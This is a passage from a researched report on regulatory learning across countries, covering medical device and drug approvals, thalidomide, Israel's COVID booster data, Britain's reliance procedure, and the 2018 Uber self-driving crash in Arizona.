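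How much the FDA could have learned from European use depended on a device's route to American approval. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, a news report on the study, gives a median gap of 36.3 months between European and American approval for devices that needed a full American review. The gap was one month for devices that entered as "substantially equivalent" to an older one. These made up 40% of the devices approved in both places, and the FDA could have learned very little about them from a month of European use.

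A long gap between approvals can overstate how much patients abroad used a device before the stricter country approved it, because public health systems often decide whether to pay for a device only after it is certified. According to a summary by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, Basu and Hassenplug found that patients in the United States got high-risk devices as soon as or sooner than patients in Germany, France, Italy and Britain.

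The FDA criticised the European system in a 2012 report on twelve kinds of device that Europe had approved and the United States had not. Star Tribune's *Dubious devices?* (2012) lists them, including a sealant for lung incisions, a brand of breast implant, a breast cancer detector and more than 160 skin fillers. FDAnews' *EU-Style Device Approval Poses Patient Safety Risks, FDA Says* (2012) describes the agency's argument that these products posed severe risks or did not work as intended, and that Europe's limited testing had failed to predict this. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, had earlier likened European practice to treating patients as guinea pigs, according to RAPS.

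The FDA's report is useful as a list of failures, but the agency was defending its own slower approvals and chose the examples. The report does not count the devices that helped Europeans years before Americans could get them, or show that the FDA learned of the dangers from injuries to European patients. The agency complained that Europe had no central reports of injuries and recalls, which made it hard to tell when a device was too dangerous. Cohen (2012), in *The lack of implant regulation in Europe is finally starting to bite*, noted that Europe did not publish the evidence behind its approvals either.

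Better records might have shown a smaller or larger difference between the US and European systems. MPO (2011), a trade magazine for device makers, described a study that found an average of 21 serious recalls a year in each system between 2005 and 2009. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of research on both systems, found one such comparison, conducted by a consulting firm and funded by AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association. Equal totals may hide a real difference, because a system with less complete records will appear to have fewer recalls.

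According to the same review, researchers wrote to the manufacturers of 192 devices that were the subject of British safety alerts to ask for basic facts, such as who had approved the device and on what clinical data, and four manufacturers supplied them.

### European doctors waiting for American trials

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, looked for evidence of learning in doctors' behavior. They collected monthly prices and sales of coronary stents, tubes that hold open arteries in the heart, from American and European hospitals between 2004 and 2013. On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But researchers had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents sold exclusively in Europe, compared with 85% of those with FDA approval,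 and the trials of FDA-approved stents were almost five times as large.

Some stents were already on sale in Europe while their makers ran the trials that the FDA required. European doctors' use of these stents became steadier and increased, as we would expect if the trials were reassuring them. Their use of stents that were not in American trials neither became steadier nor increased. Grennan and Town considered other explanations, including that doctors were learning from their own patients, and concluded that news from the American trials fitted the data best. They estimate that doctors learned practically nothing from ordinary European use, which they attribute to the lack of any system linking each stent to what happened to the patient.

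In the stent market, permissive Europe was free riding on stricter testing in the United States. Grennan and Town estimate that if the United States had tested as little as Europe did, the benefit Europeans got from stents would have fallen by 6.4%. Thomas Hwang told TCTMD that European doctors sensibly wait for American results before recommending a device to patients.

The finding is limited to stents, a mature product with attentive specialist users. Both systems also applied a similar safety standard, so the extra information was mostly about how well each stent worked. The finding measures learning by doctors, whereas a regulator might notice a cluster of deaths that does not show up in sales. Still, it is direct evidence that others can learn almost nothing from ten months of use by thousands of patients if nobody records the outcomes. Grennan and Town calculate that if data collected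 after approval were as informative as a trial and cost nothing extra, the total gain to patients and makers would rise by 15–18%.

The European Union adopted stricter rules in 2017 that took effect in 2021 and require more data on high-risk devices before and after approval. On an LSE blog, Grennan and Town called this a step in the right direction, at least for stents, because trials 16 to 17 months longer than the old rules required did better in their model.

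The effect on launch order is less clear. Drug companies moved their first launches to America when the FDA became quicker, which suggests that device companies will also launch more products there first. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* (2025) still describes many devices as reaching Europe first, but its evidence that these devices have more recalls appears to come from products approved under the old rules. It also quotes a notified body that declined to release clinical data because they were commercially sensitive, so it may remain difficult to learn from European devices even if fewer launch there first. Data are also limited in the United States. *From Registry to Reality* (2025) notes that even among high-risk devices, only a small minority have data on how patients fared.

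### Withdrawals that other countries did not follow

Reports of injuries abroad can also be useful to a country that already sells the product. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records and the medical literature for drugs that governments or companies withdrew between 1953 and 2013 because of side effects. Of the 462 drugs, 43 (9%) were withdrawn worldwide and 179 in a single country.

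Many drugs reach only a few countries, and the researchers did not know where each one had been on sale, so some of the 179 may not have been sold anywhere else. Regulators can also judge the same facts differently. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015), by the same three researchers, describes how troglitazone was withdrawn in Britain because of deaths from liver damage, while the company kept selling it in the United States with a label calling for closer monitoring of the liver.

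Countries have disagreed for decades about the painkiller metamizole. Doctors recorded the first death from it in 1952, and Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974. Sweden brought it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it but changed its labels. Sweden's two reversals probably reflect real uncertainty about the drug, which gave neighbouring countries some reason not to copy its decisions.

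Case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients, were the best evidence available for 71% of the 462 withdrawn drugs, so regulators abroad could often reasonably have found the evidence unconvincing. That share fell from 85% for withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008.

These explanations fit Africa less well. Onakpoya and colleagues found 63 drugs withdrawn there, compared with 309 in Europe, and African countries tended to take longer to act after the first report of harm. The researchers cite a World Health Organization estimate that only 4% of African countries had even moderately developed systems for monitoring drug safety. Many African regulators license imported drugs based on assessments made elsewhere. If they have no way to follow foreign withdrawals, they can leave a drug licensed after other countries have withdrawn it.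 *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* (2019) documents the same problem among the drugs that governments consider most important.

The timing of withdrawals also limits what a strict country can learn before it decides on a drug. Among drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn, the median time from launch was four years to the first published report of the harm and ten years to the first withdrawal anywhere. In Grabowski and Wang's data, the median American launch lag was three months for standard drugs and zero for priority drugs. The United States therefore decided on most new drugs long before a foreign withdrawal could have informed its decision.

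### What patients lose by waiting

Waiting longer would bring more foreign evidence, but patients would go without the drug in the meantime. In the 1970s, William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States and found that many reached Americans late. Later research that Olson cites found that drugs became available in Britain an average of 27.7 months earlier than in the United States between 1977 and 1987. The gap was 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 2.9 years for cancer drugs.

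The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a stricter 1962 American drug law had cost consumers far more than it saved them. The average number of innovative drugs approved fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s, but the decline seems to have begun before the law, so it is hard to say how much of it the law caused. *Deadly Overcaution*, an article from the free-market advocacy group CEI, makes the narrower complaint that Congress responded to thalidomide, a safety disaster, by requiring proof that drugs work. The stent study partly answers this complaint, because the trials that European doctors found useful were the extra ones the FDA required to show effectiveness.

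Delay also affects which drugs companies try to develop. Grabowski and Wang cite estimates that one more year before approval raises the cost of developing a drug by 9–10%. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) compared diseases by how long the FDA takes to review their drugs, and found that three extra months of review was associated with one fewer drug in development. Other economists have estimated large gains to consumers from faster reviews. Olson thinks those figures are too high because the economists infer a drug's value from what people buy, and insured patients don't pay the full price.

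Grabowski and Wang's formula can be used to estimate roughly which drugs are worth waiting for. It predicts that a 12-month lag prevents about 17 serious reports a year for an average drug, or about 50 over the three years they studied. If doctors report one serious reaction in ten, the lag prevents about 500 reactions. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the drug would have prevented fewer than about 500 equally serious events during the year of delay. It is probably worthwhile for a new blood-pressure pill that resembles ten others, because patients already have nearly everything it offers. It is not worthwhile for a drug that treats a common fatal disease with no other treatment, even if the drug's risks are several times higher than average.

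Regulators may not weigh the risks of approval and delay equally, however. Grabowski and Wang describe a long-standing argument that an official who approves a dangerous drug faces a public scandal, while the patients who die waiting for a good one are hard to identify. Like the politicians in Rose-Ackerman's model, such an official has a personal reason to let other countries approve a drug first, even when patients at home would benefit from earlier approval.

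## How drug regulators use foreign experience and foreign decisions

Statistics can suggest that drugs approved late do less harm, but they can't show whether an official acted because of what happened abroad. Records of individual decisions sometimes can. In 1961 foreign evidence about thalidomide reached an American official late and mostly by luck. In 2021 Israel collected evidence on a vaccine under a contract and presented it to the FDA in person. The formal schemes that regulators now call reliance mostly pass on another agency's judgement of the manufacturer's own trials, rather than evidence of this kind.

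### Thalidomide in the United States

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. According to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*, the drug reached Britain in 1958 and eventually 46 countries, and advertisements called it completely safe. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness.

In September 1960 the American company Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide. If the agency did not object within 60 days, approval was automatic. It gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the month before, because a sleeping pill looked like an easy case for a beginner. In an oral history published by the FDA, Kelsey recalled that all three reviewers found faults. The chemist could read German and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist pointed out that animals absorbed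 the drug poorly, which might be why large doses did not hurt them. Kelsey thought most of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were testimonials.

None of these objections was based on harm abroad. If anything, the foreign record helped the drug at first. Kelsey suspected that Merrell had submitted a weak application because European sales made approval look like a formality.

That changed when Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960. Leslie Florence, a Scottish general practitioner, described patients who had taken thalidomide for between eight months and two years. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* reports that they had tingling in the feet and then the hands, cold extremities and cramps at night. Kelsey came across the letter while browsing the journal, which had reached the FDA about a month late because of what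 she remembered as a mail strike.

Better evidence already existed in Germany, where nerve damage was the main reason pharmacies had stopped selling the drug without a prescription. Kelsey believed that European labels carried a warning by the time Merrell applied. The FDA learned of this only six to eight months after it received the application. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen Florence's letter but did not mention it until Kelsey asked, on about their third phone call.

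Murray then went to Europe and reported that the nerve damage was not very serious and might come from a poor diet. The FDA was unconvinced and had Merrell question American doctors who had given patients the drug for months. Several had seen cases. The nerve damage also led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. If a few months of use could injure an adult, a fetus exposed for up to nine months might be at greater risk, and other drugs had recently harmed newborns. Merrell offered to put a warning on the label but would not run a study.

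Murray answered that any problem in pregnancy would already have shown up with such a widely used drug. This is the usual inference from a clean foreign record, and here it was badly wrong. European doctors had noticed more babies with missing or shortened limbs, but nobody had systematically compared the births with what the mothers had taken.

In late 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia linked birth defects to thalidomide. Murray told the FDA on 30 November that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug. By the time other countries had followed, about 10,000 affected children had been born worldwide, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. Kelsey admitted that the news surprised her, because her worry about pregnancy had been theoretical.

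Foreign use therefore helped protect Americans, but through evidence of a lesser harm. Florence's letter gave the FDA a reason to keep asking questions for most of 1961, until the greater harm came to light. We can't know whether the FDA would have approved the drug without the letter, since its reviewers had their own objections, but Merrell might well have answered those before November.

The United States could also have helped Germany find the cause sooner. A German researcher, H. Weicker, suspected thalidomide and wrote to American centres to ask whether they had seen similar defects. Only Cincinnati, where Merrell was based, reported any. Because thalidomide was not on sale in the United States, the near absence of cases there should have been strong evidence against the drug. But Weicker believed that it was on sale there, as a letter from Grünenthal also suggested, so he concluded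 that thalidomide could not be the cause. A strict country can serve as a comparison group for permissive ones, but only if researchers know who has used the product.

Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors, while the FDA knew of only thirty or forty. The company told many of them that approval was close and that they need not keep careful records. The usual estimate is that the doctors gave the drug to nearly 20,000 patients. Merrell sent its first warning letters in December 1961 to only a limited group of doctors, and the rest did not hear until early 1962.

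The FDA asked for the complete list in April 1962, after Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist, showed Kelsey photographs and case histories from six weeks of enquiries in Germany. Inspectors then visited the doctors one by one. The agency found about 17 affected births, and in roughly half of them the mother had obtained the drug abroad. Kelsey thought the count was incomplete because it left out miscarriages and stillbirths, and because many doctors had kept no proper records. Some later writers think the true number was much higher.

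The scandal over these samples, more than the disaster in Europe, seems to have moved Congress to act. A bill to tighten drug law that had been stuck for five or six years passed unanimously within months of the news. Under the 1962 law and the rules that followed it, a company had to show the FDA its evidence before testing a drug on people, name the doctors involved and report alarming side effects immediately. Doctors had to obtain patients' consent. These changes mostly dealt with failures in American testing, but they also gave the FDA better records of its own. Kelsey said that other countries adopted similar rules.

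### Israel's data on booster doses

Israel was no more permissive than the United States when vaccination against COVID-19 began, since the FDA had authorised Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020. Israel offered a quick national campaign with good records, and Pfizer agreed to supply the doses.

The *Real-World Epidemiological Evidence Collaboration Agreement* (2021), dated 6 January, sets out the terms between the Israeli Ministry of Health and Pfizer. Pfizer agreed to deliver vaccine quickly enough for Israel to keep vaccinating towards herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune to stop the disease from spreading widely. In return, Globes reported, Israel would supply data that let Pfizer judge the vaccine sooner. Each week the ministry had to send totals for cases, hospitalisations, severe cases, patients on ventilators, deaths and people vaccinated, with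 breakdowns by age and other characteristics. Either side could publish results after showing the other a draft, and the ministry could keep publishing its public health data.

About two million Israelis had received a first dose by the time the agreement became public. The Jerusalem Post's *What exactly is health minister sharing with Pfizer* described the country as a "test-state" for the rest of the world.

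This resembles the payment in the economic models that persuades a reluctant country to go first, except that the company provided it, as early doses, and other governments got much of the benefit without contributing. The contract also shows what the company wanted to know, since all the weekly counts it lists measure the disease or the number of people vaccinated, and none measures side effects. Israel monitored side effects too, which turned out to matter a great deal to the FDA.

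Israel approved boosters before the United States did, starting on 30 July 2021 with a third dose for people aged 60 and over. In late August Pfizer asked the FDA to approve a booster for everyone aged 16 and over. The main worry was myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that the vaccine occasionally causes, mostly in young men after the second dose. Pfizer had given boosters to only 329 people in its trial, and none had developed myocarditis. In American reports, the rate among boys of 16 and 17, the group at highest risk, was about 75 cases per million doses. At that rate, even if all 329 people had been boys of that age, the chance of seeing even one case would have been only 2.4%.

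Sharon Alroy-Preis, the head of public health at the Israeli ministry, presented the country's results to the FDA's outside advisers on 17 September. The contract also names her as one of the people who would settle disputes over publication. The Israeli study covered about 1.1 million people aged 60 and over. Its main finding was that confirmed infections were lower by a factor of 11.3 among those who had received a booster, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA Advisory Committee Supports COVID-19 Boosters for Some People*.

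The advisers voted 16 to 2 against boosters for everyone aged 16 and over, then 18 to 0 in favour for people aged 65 and over or at high risk of severe illness. Both votes fit the Israeli evidence, which was strongest for older people, although the advisers also had American and British studies. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2021) acknowledges that the agency had not independently reviewed the Israeli safety data, and that the data covered a short period and few people under 20. FDA's briefing for the meeting, *Application for licensure of a booster dose for COMIRNATY (COVID-19 Vaccine, mRNA)* (2021), had also warned that American studies might best represent the vaccine's effect on Americans.

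The FDA had good reasons to be cautious. People who get a booster early may differ from those who wait, for example by being more careful or more willing to take a test. The Israeli ministry had also already begun its booster campaign and would probably not have welcomed evidence that boosters didn't help.

Two months later the FDA had more evidence, because Israel had by then given boosters to younger adults and updated its myocarditis figures. *CBER Assessment of booster dose of Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine* (Cho, 2021) reports that, among males aged 16 to 40, the risk after a third dose looked closer to the risk after the first dose than to the higher risk after the second. Pfizer had based its own estimate on the second dose, and even then expected only about 25 cases per million boosters among men aged 18 to 29. On 19 November the FDA's reviewers recommended boosters for all adults.

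Other evidence pointed the same way. A new trial of 10,125 people, which the FDA had not yet formally reviewed, found that a booster cut infections by 95%, and American cases were rising, so we can't say that Israel's data decided the matter. But Israel supplied most of the direct evidence on the FDA's main safety concern, and the trial was too small to settle a risk of a few dozen cases per million.

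The arrangement continued in April 2022, when Israeli officials presented results on a fourth dose to the FDA's advisers. They disclosed the data agreement in *Protection by 4th dose of BNT162b2 against Omicron in Israel* (Alroy-Preis and Milo, 2022) and stated that Pfizer had seen only the final results of the booster study.

### Relying on another regulator's assessment

In both cases the FDA considered foreign experience and made its own decision. Reliance requires less work from the second regulator, although the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on good reliance practices still holds it responsible for the decision. The guidance distinguishes reliance from recognition, in which a regulator accepts another's decision as its own. It also says the product must be essentially the same in both places, since a different dose, formula or factory could make the first assessment irrelevant.

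Britain's International Recognition Procedure, which began on 1 January 2024, is reliance in this sense despite its name. Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), still carries out a targeted assessment and can refuse approval. MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure* (2025) describes the steps as of September 2025.

First, the company needs an approval from a reference regulator. The reference regulators are the authorities of Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Singapore, Japan and the United States, the European Medicines Agency, and the national authorities of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The product must have the same composition and form as the one the reference regulator approved. That regulator must have done its own full review, and an emergency authorisation does not count.

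Second, the company fills in an eligibility form that sorts the application into Route A or Route B. For some products it has to send the form at least six weeks before applying.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the foreign approval | Up to 2 years | Up to 10 years, occasionally more |
| Time limit | 60 days | 110 days |
| Pause for the company to answer questions | None | One, of up to 60 days |
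| Median time, September 2026 | 60 days | 109 days |
| Typical products | Those that meet none of the Route B criteria | First-in-class medicines, conditional approvals, gene and cell therapies, medicines for rare diseases |

Third, the company submits the full file that the reference regulator saw, including its answers to that regulator's questions. It also submits proof of the approval, every available version of the assessment reports, the approved product information, and a list of any differences between the file sent to MHRA and the one sent to the reference regulator. Everything has to be in English, and MHRA's supplementary guidance on the *International Recognition Procedure* (2025) allows only personal information to be blacked out. The company has to obtain these documents itself because the reference regulator has no duty to send them.

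A covering letter must then state whether any other reference regulator has refused, suspended or withdrawn the product, and why. It must also summarise the product's worldwide regulatory history.

Once the MHRA has checked that the application is complete, the clock starts. If the MHRA finds major objections to a Route A application that the company cannot resolve within 60 days, the application may move to Route B. On Route B, the MHRA can consult its independent advisers, the Commission on Human Medicines. If major objections remain at day 110, the application moves to the ordinary national timetable of 210 days. The MHRA's revised *International Recognition Procedure* (2026) adds guidance on scope and the initial check.

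The scheme is quick. The median times for September 2026 are within the limits on both routes (MHRA, 2026), and the earlier target for a national application was 150 days. But a median equal to the limit suggests that reviewers use all the time they have. Pharmacy Business quotes Medicines UK, which represents makers of generic drugs, as saying that 85% of applications based on an EU approval finish in under three months. The group also says that 90% of national applications finish within 12 months. According to the MHRA's impact report, only 39 of the 921 medicines it approved in the year to March 2026 were new. Most of the savings from any faster route are therefore likely to be on copies and new versions of medicines doctors already know well.

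Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure* reports one adviser's view that applications based on an approval outside the EU are more likely to draw questions and end up on Route B. The rules make this plausible. An application for a generic goes to Route B if the company bought the original drug for comparison outside Britain and the European Economic Area. So does one whose assessment relied on a technical guideline that Britain has not adopted. Britain inherited most of its drug rules from the EU, so a European assessment usually covers what a British reviewer would ask about.

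Britain uses Switzerland and Singapore as references, and both also rely on other regulators. Swiss law lets the country's regulator, Swissmedic, take account of results from countries with comparable controls. Singapore has a shorter review for products that at least two of its reference agencies, which include Britain's MHRA, have already approved. Regulators could therefore end up relying on each other's approvals without any of them reading the data. Britain's requirement that the reference regulator must have done its own full review prevents this, at least in principle.

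Under Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, a company applies to several countries at about the same time for approval of a cancer drug. Their regulators share questions and findings during the review, and then each makes its own decision. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* lists the project as one of the reliance routes into Britain.

### Which way assessments and experience travel

These schemes are weak evidence that strict countries learn from permissive ones, because a regulator can rely on a foreign decision without any experience of the product in use. Britain does not require evidence from ordinary patients abroad. For a medicine going through the EU's central procedure, it accepts a favourable opinion from the European agency's scientific committee, which a company can have before the drug is on sale anywhere in Europe. Route A is open only for two years after the foreign approval, and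 an application goes to Route B if there are newer safety data than the reference regulator saw. The Route B rule is sensible because someone should review the new data, but it means that a company that wants a quick decision does best to apply before use by patients abroad has produced any.

Britain also excludes emergency authorisations from the foreign decisions it recognises, however widely the product has been used. The FDA's 2021 decisions on boosters drew on experience with more than a million people in Israel, yet no company could have used them to seek recognition in Britain. The exclusion does protect Britain from hasty decisions.

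Joint review gives regulators even less chance to learn from a drug's use abroad. If several countries approve a cancer drug within weeks of one another, none can first see how it affects patients elsewhere. Patients get the drug sooner, but those in every country are exposed to any rare side effect at the same time. Regulators may also detect the side effect sooner if they pool reports, because more people are taking the drug. A country that wants to learn from its neighbour's experience has to accept some delay, which these schemes aim to remove.

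Regulators learn from drug use abroad mainly through side-effect reports, journals, warnings between agencies, and companies' required reports, rather than through recognition of foreign decisions. Under the British guidance, recognition does not replace a company's safety reporting. If the reference regulator concludes that a drug's risks outweigh its benefits, the company must tell the MHRA without delay, even if the foreign review is unfinished.

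Assessments mostly go from the well-funded agencies on the reference lists to regulators with few staff, and many African regulators use them when they license imported drugs. Experience with a drug can also go the other way. A doctor in a small country without a working drug agency could be the first to notice a rare reaction, as a general practitioner and a geneticist were with thalidomide. However, the British covering letter has to give the reasons for a refusal or withdrawal only if another reference regulator made it. A suspension in Brazil or India would appear, if at all, in the summary of worldwide history. A regulator might reasonably give less weight to a decision made with few resources, but the injuries that prompted it may be just as real.

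Olson found that faster FDA reviews drew many first drug launches to the United States. As a result, the country has often supplied both the first assessment of a drug and the first experience of its use. Although the FDA is widely trusted as a demanding regulator, it is the permissive one for those drugs because it allowed their use first.

If the United States had relied on European judgement in 1960, Americans would have been taking thalidomide by that Christmas. A modern reliance scheme would probably not have repeated the error in quite that way, because such schemes rely on full reviews, and Britain then had no authority that vetted new drugs before sale. But the example shows the value of having a second team review the application independently. Three reviewers in Washington found faults in it before anyone there had heard that the drug could damage nerves.

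Regulators therefore have reason to watch for changes in the agencies they trust. In spring 2025 the US government cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. Peter Marks, the FDA's vaccine chief, who had handled the 2021 memorandum on boosters for all adults, resigned under pressure and accused the health secretary of not wanting truth and transparency about vaccines. Britain's September 2025 guidance still listed the FDA as a reference regulator.

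Two parts of the British procedure offer some protection if American standards slip. The MHRA receives every available version of the FDA's assessment, so it may be able to see where reviewers raised objections that their superiors overruled. If the FDA's reviewers start to follow guidelines that Britain has not adopted, their assessments go to Route B. Neither helps much if the reports become less detailed, because a reviewer with 60 days has little time to do the missing work.

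## The 2018 Uber crash in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first fatal crash involving a developmental self-driving system. Companies testing self-driving cars in Arizona at the time did not have to show a regulator safety evidence first or report alarming incidents, whereas the FDA has required both from companies testing new drugs on Americans since the 1960s. Federal investigators later published a detailed account of the crash, so we can trace this case from exposure to the risk through to use of the evidence.

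### How Uber came to test in Arizona

California adopted its first rules for testing automated vehicles in September 2014. Companies needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and they had to use specially trained operators and test in controlled conditions first. They also had to report crashes and, once a year, how often the operator or the system had switched off automated driving.

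In Arizona, by contrast, Governor Doug Ducey issued an executive order in August 2015 that allowed testing self-driving cars on public roads with or without a person in the car. The order required only that someone inside or outside the car direct it if necessary, and it did not instruct the state's transportation department to ask for applications.

In December 2016 Uber began running self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it did not need one because a person was always monitoring the car. California revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed the company with "open arms and wide open roads" and criticised California's regulation, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona.

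The large differences between Arizona's and California's rules may not have mattered much to the crash. Uber obtained a California permit in 2017 and was testing in San Francisco again by March 2018. All its Volvo test cars used the same self-driving system, so California's permit process had not screened out the software that failed in Tempe. California also allowed a single operator per car.

On 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash, Ducey issued a new order requiring companies that tested cars with nobody inside to state in writing that the cars met a few basic requirements. The state had no process for checking these statements. Uber always had an operator in the car, so it still did not have to submit anything.

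### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs and video. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. At 9:58 p.m. it was travelling at about 44 mph in the right lane while Herzberg crossed from the left, away from any crosswalk.

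| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
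| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg more than four seconds before the software recognised an emergency. Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of where the object had been. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as something that had just appeared, although she was walking across the road. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles would usually follow their lane. It did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people doing so.

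At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and only hard braking could have prevented a collision. Uber had programmed the system to hold off braking for one second in such emergencies because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began.

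After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Hard braking could no longer do so, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking at the system's maximum force from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 to 27 mph, depending on how quickly the brakes took hold. This calculation ignores Uber's separate limit on how abruptly braking could begin.

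The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and found that a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

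### The operator and the company

Uber relied on the operator to make up for these limitations. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause.

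The NTSB also considered this kind of inattention predictable. People are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail. Researchers call this problem automation complacency and have documented it in aviation, air traffic control and shipping. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two.

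Uber's cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, usually after someone had reported a problem, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The company's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

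The NTSB concluded that Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's insufficient oversight had all contributed to the crash. It criticised NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, for relying on voluntary guidance. NHTSA encouraged companies to submit safety self-assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California.

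### What Arizona could have known earlier

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but Arizona required no reports, so the company kept what it learned to itself. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode across its sites. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. In two, a passer-by vandalised a stationary car. In one, an Uber car hit a bollard, and in the last, an operator who had taken over to avoid an oncoming vehicle hit a parked car.

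Even if Arizona had received this list, it would probably not have learned that the software could lose track of a pedestrian. The 18 phone violations would have been a much better warning, but California's reporting rules, as the NTSB describes them, did not cover those either. The NTSB also cites the criticism that counting disengagements gives companies a reason to keep a system engaged when it should hand over control. A reporting rule helps only if it covers the right things. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes, but that would not have covered operators using their phones on uneventful trips.

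The evidence became public mainly through the federal investigation. Uber gave the NTSB its data, and Tempe police obtained the records of what the operator had been streaming. Eight days after Herzberg's death, Ducey ordered the state to suspend Uber's testing. Other companies could continue testing under the same rules. The NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, 20 months after the crash.

### What happened to the recommendations

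The NTSB made six recommendations. The outcomes below come from the April 2026 status list in the NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* and the closing dates in its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*.

| Recipient | What the NTSB recommended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing on public roads | Open; NTSB rates the response unacceptable |
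| NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments, including how companies monitor operators | Open; NTSB rates the response unacceptable |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators | Open; NTSB is awaiting a response |
| Arizona | Have experts review each application before granting a permit | Open; NTSB is awaiting a response |
| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt both measures proposed for Arizona | Closed in December 2020 |
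| Uber | Finish building a safety management system | Closed in April 2024 |

The two closed recommendations went to an association that can only advise its members and to a company that had by then sold its self-driving unit. NTSB (2023) classed the association's response as acceptable, which means only that the association passed the message on to the states, whether or not they acted on it. In June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing automated vehicles.

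Arizona's response was the weakest. AZPM, a public broadcaster in southern Arizona, reported that a spokesman for the governor promised to review the recommendations. In March 2021 the state passed a law on autonomous vehicles, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2813* (2021), but five years later the NTSB was still waiting for an answer. Arizona is therefore not an example of a permissive state learning from its own accident.

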